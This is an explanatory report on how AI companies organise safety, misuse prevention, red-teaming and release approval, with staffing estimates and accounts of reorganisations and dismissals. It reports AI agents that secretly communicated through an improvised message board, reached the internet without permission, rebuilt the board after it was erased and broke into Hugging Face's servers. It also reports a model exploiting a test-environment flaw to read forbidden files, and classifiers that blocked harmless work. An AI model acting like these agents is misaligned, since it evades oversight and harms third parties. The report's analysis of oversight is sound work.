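| Classifier engineering | Classifiers and probes, with thresholds for acting on a score | Reviewers, who receive the flags |
| Enforcement and human review | Warnings, bans, decisions on appeals, and corrections of false alarms | Classifier engineers |
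| Threat intelligence | Case files on attackers and their methods | Enforcement staff, policy writers and other companies |
| Red-teaming | Working attacks and a record of the effort they took | Classifier engineers and model trainers |
| Assessment of catastrophic risks | A judgement on whether the model has reached a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are adequate | The executives who decide on release |

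In practice, the work is cyclical. Suppose investigators discover customers using a model to forge invoices from real suppliers. The usage policy already bans fraud, but the classifier engineers need to know whether every invoice bearing another company's name counts as fraud. A policy writer decides which invoices are allowed, the engineers train a classifier on examples of allowed and banned invoices, and red-teamers try to evade it. Once the classifier is running, reviewers notice that it keeps flagging bookkeepers who are replacing lost invoices. Unless the reviewers tell the policy writer and the engineers, the bookkeepers will continue to be blocked.

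Human reviewers check automated classifiers as well as customers. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older description of its enforcement work, says that staff regularly audit the company's classifiers and that unusual cases go into a queue for a person to decide. Anthropic also shares information with governments or other AI companies when it sees sufficiently worrying violations on other platforms.

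Outsiders see only some of this work. OpenAI's *Safety*, a list of publications, includes a threat report, a new version of the company's rules for model behaviour and a safety report on a new model, all from October 2026. Such documents rarely include reviewers' decisions or classifiers' thresholds, which affect far more customers day to day.

### Anthropic's Safeguards team

Anthropic gives most of the work of preventing misuse to one team, called Safeguards. It includes specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. The team writes the Usage Policy, builds the classifiers and investigates attackers, but it depends on separate fine-tuning teams to change Claude itself.

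The two groups discuss which behaviours Claude should have before training begins. If later testing reveals harmful answers, Anthropic can retrain the model or change the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. Changing the prompt is much faster, but it doesn't remove the model's underlying tendency to give such answers.

A 2025 recruitment post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, gives the best argument for keeping classifier engineering and enforcement together. The team wants to judge dual-use requests by combining the prompt, the answer and signals from the customer's account. Classifier engineers usually have the prompt and the answer, while enforcement staff know about the account, and it's easier to use that knowledge if the two groups work near each other and report to the same manager.

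According to the post, the team works on harms in the present and near future, while a different team, Alignment Science, studies misaligned models. A commenter on the post argued that most people qualified for the job should work on misalignment instead, because a safeguard on Anthropic's API doesn't prevent misuse of other companies' models or of open-weight ones. The team's leader, who had recently arrived from Google DeepMind, replied that good safeguards at one company influence others, and that Anthropic's work had influenced him while he was at Google. Another commenter thought the team's methods might also work on misaligned models. Probes are a plausible example, since a company can train one to detect deception as well as content about weapons.

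A combined team also has a weakness, because the people who build the classifiers share colleagues, and perhaps a manager, with the people who test them. Anthropic therefore needs other staff and outside testers to look at the results before a release.

### Claude Fable 5.1, from the first tests to release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, lets readers follow most of these hand-offs for a real model. Because the two share one underlying model, Anthropic had to determine what that model could do and decide how much of that capability to give ordinary customers.

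The training staff first supply snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at various points in training. They also supply a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

The evaluators use these copies to assess risk. They judged that the model had reached Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not the higher one, and acknowledged some uncertainty. In one test, the helpful-only version ran a simulated influence campaign and scored within the range Anthropic associates with a higher tier of harmful manipulation. The evaluators called this result inconclusive because the test had become too easy to separate strong models and its targets were simulated people.

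These findings determined what the classifiers had to do. Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's safeguards for biology. Its hacking results were the strongest of any model Anthropic had released, so the company chose a wider safety margin while it worked on more accurate classifiers. Test results can evidently change the safeguards even where the scaling policy sets no threshold.

Other testers sent Mythos 5.1 harmful requests to see how well its own training held up. It gave undesirable answers to single requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It was also slightly more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept a claim of authorisation that it couldn't verify, such as a hacker posing as a security tester would make. On Claude.ai, safety instructions in the system prompt improved its handling of harmful requests. But developers who use the API write their own system prompts, so their products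 don't get this improvement unless they copy the instructions, and they depend more on the classifiers.

Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and gave outside evaluators versions of Mythos 5.1 with safety training, without it, or both. METR tested the model's ability to speed up AI research, and its results agreed with Anthropic's assessment. Another evaluator saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach, which Anthropic rated low-severity. Anthropic uses the outside findings in both its risk assessment and its decision to launch.

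The work goes last to Anthropic's leaders. Under the company's scaling policy, experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the report is adequate and whether the plans for release can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision and the internal criticism. Anthropic doesn't prepare a full report for every model, but when it releases one that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis.

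Anthropic gives many of its staff a fuller version of the reports than it publishes, so they can notice if the public version leaves out something important. This is a useful protection for an employee who disagrees.

### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has moved safety work between teams several times. Its head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023. By December the company had given up looking for a successor and divided the work among three teams, according to TechYes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), citing The Information. Safety Systems would handle the safe deployment of models, Superalignment would study how to ensure that AI systems smarter than people act as humans intend, and Preparedness would assess the most advanced models for severe risks.

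Of OpenAI's teams, Preparedness matters most for decisions about release. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set it up to test models for catastrophic risks before the public could use them. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI moved him to another research role in 2024.

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the company's computing power but dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it. Both of the team's leaders had left, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other research teams (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI, closed that October when its leader resigned.

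OpenAI's Mission Alignment team opened in September 2024 and closed in early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's task as promoting the company's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes a more technical description from OpenAI, about keeping its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". OpenAI confirmed that it had given the members other roles.

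These closures are weaker evidence of neglect of API misuse than they seem, though critics often list them together as evidence that OpenAI is abandoning safety. Going by their stated tasks, none of the three teams ran classifiers, reviewed accounts or banned attackers, and a developer would probably have noticed no difference on the day any of them closed. The closures are better evidence of how short-lived a safety team at OpenAI can be. Staff who expect another reorganisation within a year or two have less reason to start long projects, and a new team may not know why its predecessor made a particular decision.

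OpenAI's reorganization in July 2026 affected the teams responsible for deployed models. Zeff reported in WIRED that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and that OpenAI's safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese.

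Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the company was folding safety into research because it was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Critics quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product.

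### Was Preparedness disbanded?

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given responsibility for biology, hacking and other risks to senior people in existing teams. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the restructuring, saying it would create "deeper integration" between research, safety, security and model development.

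OpenAI then denied the central claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, which added the statement on 18 August to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by 18 August.

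In both accounts, a different senior person is responsible for each kind of risk, but the accounts differ on whether these people still form a team. Dylan Scandinaro joined OpenAI from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* still listed a head of Preparedness on OpenAI's staff in July. According to The Next Web, Scandinaro now works on the narrower subject of self-improving AI.

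Someone still needs to look at all the risks together. An assessor who knows only hacking and one who knows only biology may each consider a model safe enough without having considered a user who steals a laboratory's unpublished data and then asks for help interpreting it. The Next Web concluded that no single team now has a complete view of the risks. OpenAI's statement partly addresses this concern, because Jain receives the findings on every subject. But a manager with many other duties is a poor substitute for a group whose only task is to compare those findings.

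### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google divides the work between two organisations. Google DeepMind develops the models and has a research team for severe risks. In 2024, that team had one branch for alignment and another, called Frontier Safety, for testing dangerous capabilities. Much of Google's threat intelligence comes from a group outside DeepMind that draws on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins. DeepMind's research can also be used in products, as it was with the Gemini probes.

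Google also separates testing from approval. The February 2025 version of the Frontier Safety Framework named three internal bodies that could review the plan for a model nearing a threshold: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The council members, like the evaluators, all work for Google.

Microsoft has a central Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for the whole company, and a red team that attacks products made by other departments. Meta moved towards embedding in November 2023, when, according to The Information, it broke up its Responsible AI team and sent most of the members to work on generative AI products. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 provides for a "risk owner" for areas such as weapons of mass destruction and hacking, similar to OpenAI's present division by subject. These documents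 describe formal responsibilities but offer little evidence about how often the people named in them change a product.

### Separate departments and embedded staff

A separate safety department has its own head, who doesn't report to the people building the product. Embedded safety staff work in research and product teams and report to those teams' managers.

The main argument for a separate safety department is independence. A manager whose bonus and reputation depend on a launch date has a reason to treat an ambiguous test result as harmless, even without meaning to be dishonest. The head of a separate department has less to lose by calling it serious. A separate department also makes it clear who made the judgement. The Next Web argues that under OpenAI's old structure, a named team was responsible for deciding whether a model had reached a critical threshold, and regulators, reporters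 or staff could identify that team afterwards.

One argument for embedding is that safety staff can act much earlier in a model's development. Those who help choose the training data can ask for a filter before pretraining begins, when it is easy to add. If a separate department first sees the model when it is finished, it can only ask for months of work to be redone. Some safeguards are also hard to build from outside the model team. For example, engineers who work on probes need access to each new model, and they have to adjust or retrain the probe when the model's activations change. The Next Web adds that a central department can become a place where warnings "go to be filed", because the people who write them can't change the code.

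Both designs look good when somebody finds a problem a year before launch, but a problem found late is harder to handle. Suppose a red-teamer finds a jailbreak ten days before a release that gets the model to help with many kinds of cyberattack. Attackers would probably need weeks to find it. The classifier engineers think they can fix it in three weeks, and the sales department has already promised the model to large customers.

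In a separate department, the red-teamer reports the finding to a head who can recommend a delay without harming her own project. But the department may spend several of the ten days persuading the engineers that the attack is realistic. Embedded staff can show the attack to the engineers they work beside, and they may find a partial fix by the end of the week. The danger is that the manager responsible for the launch then decides whether the partial fix is enough.

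The choice between embedded safety staff and a separate department depends on how many serious faults each catches early and how often each can delay a launch when a fault is found late. In an invented example, embedded staff catch 80 of every 100 serious faults early enough to fix them on schedule, and a separate department catches 50. When a fault is found late, embedded staff get the launch delayed half the time, and the separate department does so 90% of the time.

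| Outcome for 100 serious faults | Embedded staff | Separate department |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed without a delay | 80 | 50 |
| Launch delayed | 10 | 45 |
| Launched with the fault | 10 | 5 |

The embedded staff cause far fewer delays than the separate department but let through twice as many faults. To match the department, they would have to secure a delay in 75% of late cases. A company that wants to embed its safety staff should therefore be able to show that they can still stop a launch, and counting the problems they fixed early is not enough to show this.

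OpenAI's recent history gives each side some support. The company held up work on GPT-6 Astra in August, after safety had moved under research, so expensive delays were still possible under the new structure. But OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny at the time, because its models had just broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The delay is therefore weaker evidence of what the company would do under less scrutiny.

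The best-documented case of one team's warning not reaching another is the attack on Hugging Face, which involved misaligned models rather than a malicious customer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages through an improvised message board, and that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 5 July the security team began responding to an outage that the agents had caused. It removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the affected system. The rebuild happened to erase the message board, which the leaders of the response didn't know had existed, and the tests resumed. The agents had built another board by 8 July, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's servers.

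The July reorganisation came too late to explain why a warning failed to reach the right people in May. Moving the security staff into research might not have helped either, unless someone had told them what the other team had seen. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, the person on call should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

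That last rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. A company could handle the jailbreak the red-teamer found late in the same way, with a longer deadline, and delay the launch unless the product team could show that the fix worked. Embedded engineers could still make the fix, but someone outside their chain of command would judge the evidence.

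## Staff numbers and the power to delay a release

For someone outside the product team to judge a late fix, the company needs people with time to examine it and a rule that lets them say no. AI companies publish very little about how many safety staff they have, but more about who may approve a release.

### An estimate of 373 people

The best-known headcount is what the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) called a "rough estimate" in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Olson wrote that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, gives a total of about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It lists around 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and DeepMind together.

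Mentat also warns that the counting method is undisclosed and that nobody has defined a "safety role". The count can differ several-fold depending on the definition. Suppose a company with 4,000 employees has 60 alignment researchers, 80 engineers working on misuse, 40 people in policy and enforcement, and 300 contracted reviewers who are not on its payroll. Its safety staff would number 60 if only the alignment researchers counted, and 480 if all four groups did.

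| Who counts as safety staff | People | Share of workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers only | 60 | 1.5% |
| Misuse engineers only | 80 | 2% |
| Both groups | 140 | 3.5% |
| Both groups, plus policy and enforcement | 180 | 4.5% |
| All of these, plus contracted reviewers | 480 | 11.2% |

The last row counts the contractors in both the workforce and the safety staff. Both 1.5% and 11% are accurate figures for the share of this company's workforce devoted to safety, so a critic could cite the lower one and its press office the higher.

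Published counts of safety staff at real companies differ in the same way. Longterm Wiki, which collects information from other sources, reported that OpenAI had about 30 safety researchers in 2024 and that 14 of them left that year. The 2026 estimate of about 200 covers a much broader group, so the two numbers don't show that OpenAI's safety staff grew sevenfold.

The total workforce is also changing quickly. Evans (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year. Two hundred safety staff would be 4.4% of the smaller number and 2.5% of the larger. Anthropic had roughly 2,000 employees in February (Olson, 2026, *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*) and roughly 5,000 by June (Mentat, *The first frontier lab files*), so a March figure for the percentage of staff working on safety was probably out of date by the summer.

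Much of the new hiring is in sales. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions over about a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Hiring salespeople lowers the percentage of staff who work on safety, even if nobody leaves a safety team. The lower percentage may still matter, because more customers mean more accounts to review.

Other measures also miss some of the work against misuse. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers into safety and other research. A count of publications leaves out account reviewers, who don't write papers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they divide their computing power, which would be harder to inflate by renaming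 jobs. But a probe that uses almost no computing power would hardly change that figure, however much misuse it stopped.

### The staff Anthropic moved before Fable 5

Companies can also reassign staff at short notice. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic transferred people from various teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards against hacking. Olson's estimate was published in March, too early to include them.

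Anthropic didn't give the starting number, so the doubling could mean 10 extra people or 100. It also didn't say which teams lost staff or how long the transfers lasted. If the new engineers came from other safety work, the total number of safety staff didn't change.

The transfer is good evidence that Anthropic treated the problem as urgent. It also suggests that the regular team was too small for a model this capable. Adding engineers couldn't give the team much more time, though, and Fable 5 still launched with classifiers that blocked a lot of harmless work.

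Some jobs require a minimum number of staff. After the June shutdown, Anthropic promised that a team would monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, which requires just over four full-time employees, not counting cover for illness and holidays.

Beyond such minimums, the number of staff matters less than whether their objections can delay a release. Two hundred people who can only make recommendations may have less effect on a release than one person who must approve it. But that person also needs staff to run the tests and notice what the product team left out.

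### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company recommends what safeguards a dangerous model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

Before a launch, the advisory group reads one report on what the model can do and another on how well its safeguards work. It then judges the remaining risk and advises leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, as OpenAI explained when it updated the framework in April 2025. Because it only advises, the group can't veto a launch. According to the newsletter Obsolete, its leaders serve one-year terms, which OpenAI said would balance experience with fresh perspectives. The framework doesn't name the members. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the group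 in 2025, left the company in July 2026.

The board committee has more power. OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was an original member but had left the committee by the time Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair in September 2024.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained concessions from OpenAI in return for allowing it to restructure in October 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical report by staff of two advocacy groups, describes these concessions. The committee now belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company and can require safeguards or halt a release. When directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits.

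The report also describes the committee's weaknesses. Its members are part-time, and the report found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. In September, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who didn't also sit on the company's board. OpenAI hasn't published the contract that gives the committee its rights or explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. Releasing a new model presumably qualifies, but it is less clear whether the committee would have a say if OpenAI loosened a classifier on a model already on sale. That change could expose the public to as much misuse as a careless launch.

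The framework was also out of date. OpenAI had promised to add further safeguards to it before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before OpenAI did so. In August the company said it would revise the framework.

OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's SB 53 and the European code of practice. It says that OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk sufficiently. It refers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides. Not For Private Gain regards the newer document as a watered-down version of the older one, while OpenAI describes it as a legal baseline that its own practices sometimes exceed. If the critics are right, some of OpenAI's strongest promises are in the older document, which a regulator would find harder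 to enforce.

### Who can stop one at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead with a release. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only when the company justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that competitors have weaker safeguards.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Safety Advisory Group | Experts who write the risk report, and colleagues who criticise it |
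| Decision | OpenAI's leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Check from above | Board committee that can halt a release | Board and trust, which must approve some decisions |

On paper OpenAI's check is stronger, because its committee has an explicit right to halt any release. Anthropic's trust can ask for an outside review of a risk report, which could give it information that OpenAI's part-time committee may lack. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Anthropic's board and trust weak and open to influence from investors. It argues that fundraising and competition shape the company's decisions more than its formal rules do. Anthropic's one well-documented period offline, in June, followed a government order, so it doesn't show whether the company's own officers would have withdrawn a flagship model.

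### Delays, and pressure to avoid them

The best evidence that OpenAI's committee uses its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Kolter said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of models, and that its requests for more data had held up a release on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain's account of the testimony doesn't specify which models the committee delayed, why or for how long. Because the company accepted the requests Kolter described, the committee's power to overrule an unwilling chief executive remains untested, as far as the public knows.

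The delays to Astra are better documented. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring added about 20% in computing costs. These measures are expensive, but the pause in training was a response to misbehaving agents, not customers. The delay to Astra's release is more relevant here because OpenAI used part of it to strengthen protections against hackers. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether the advisory group, the leadership or the board committee ordered any of this.

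Decisions below board level can matter just as much. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to the test that later led to the break-in, but advised that stopping it "was not required". A board committee can't halt something it doesn't know about. The same could happen with misuse if a reviewer saw signs of a new jailbreak and decided they weren't worth reporting.

Providers face considerable pressure to release models quickly. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's practices were still "really rigorous" and that such descriptions weren't very fair. Automated tests can do in hours what once took weeks, so shorter testing isn't always worse, but it leaves human testers less time to find unfamiliar attacks.

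Releases have also come closer together. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 69 days after that. Both were updates to an existing model, and updates may need less testing than new models. Even so, a three-week delay would have been 30% of the gap before Fable 5.2, compared with 6% of a yearly cycle. The same delay therefore takes up a larger share of the time in which a company's model is the newest on sale.

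Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research and was first author of *Constitutional Classifiers*, resigned in February 2026. Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026) quotes his letter as saying that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Sharma was in a good position to know, but the quoted passage mentions no release or safeguard, so it can't show that Anthropic launched a model against its safety staff's advice.

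OpenAI also left an important safety job open for months. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela gave up the post of head of Preparedness in spring 2025, and the new head arrived the following February. *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that the company was advertising the job in December at $555,000 a year plus equity, which suggests that the problem wasn't a lack of money. OpenAI launched GPT-5 during the gap, but the advisory group was still there to review the launch, so the vacancy doesn't mean that nobody was responsible.

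### The dismissals and resignations of autumn 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI initially said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). They allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation.

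*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the researchers replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, accusing the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. They feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. OpenAI maintained that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

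The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because someone can break a confidentiality rule for the sake of safety, and a company can enforce such a rule sincerely and still frighten its other employees. OpenAI also has good reasons to keep some details of its safeguards secret. Outsiders can't judge whether dismissing the researchers was fair, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed what they shared or what they had permission to share.

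Korbak and Balesni described work on misaligned agents and monitoring models, so their dismissal is not evidence that OpenAI weakened its classifiers or stopped banning attackers. Three people are also only 1.5% of a safety staff of 200. The danger to misuse safeguards is indirect, because an engineer who finds that a filter misses a common jailbreak may now hesitate to discuss it frankly with an outside tester.

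OpenAI has since created a formal way to hold some of these conversations. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. The rules cover discussions with employees, dispute resolution and the publication of results. With these assessments, OpenAI kept its promise to admit outside monitors, as the researchers had urged in their letter.

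David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). His resignation bears more directly on misuse, because outsiders rely on those reports for figures such as Astra's refusal rate. His criticism is a reason to want independent checks on such figures, but it doesn't show that any are wrong.

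Some departures were unrelated to safety. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reports that the heads of safety systems and ethics left the same summer as the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. Its sources described a general leadership change before an expected public offering.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio called on safety-minded employees to quit. The case for leaving is strongest for staff who have no real say over releases, because their presence may reassure the public without changing anything. In 2025, the head of Anthropic's misuse team made a case for staying when he argued that good safeguards at one company influence the others.

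The choice also depends on the job. An alignment researcher can often continue at a university or a non-profit, using open-weight models, but an engineer who maintains a provider's classifiers needs access to the provider's traffic and models. If many such engineers left at once, fewer people would repair the API's defences while customers kept using it, unless the engineers' departure persuaded the company to slow down.

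### What the law protects

California's SB 53 includes whistleblower protections, which took effect in 2026, for staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish these employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report.

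METR is a private organisation and is not on that list, so the law offers little obvious help to someone dismissed for sharing information with it. A wider federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, was introduced in May 2025 with three sponsors from each party.

Contracts can also discourage people from speaking out. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, Anthropic once put non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the company, into severance agreements and dropped them only after a public outcry over similar clauses at OpenAI.

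California's protection is narrow for most API misuse. An engineer who learns that a provider is ignoring a ring of romance scammers would struggle to call it a catastrophic danger, because such fraud falls far below the law's threshold. Unless the provider had also broken its published framework or another part of SB 53, the engineer would have to rely on general employment law.
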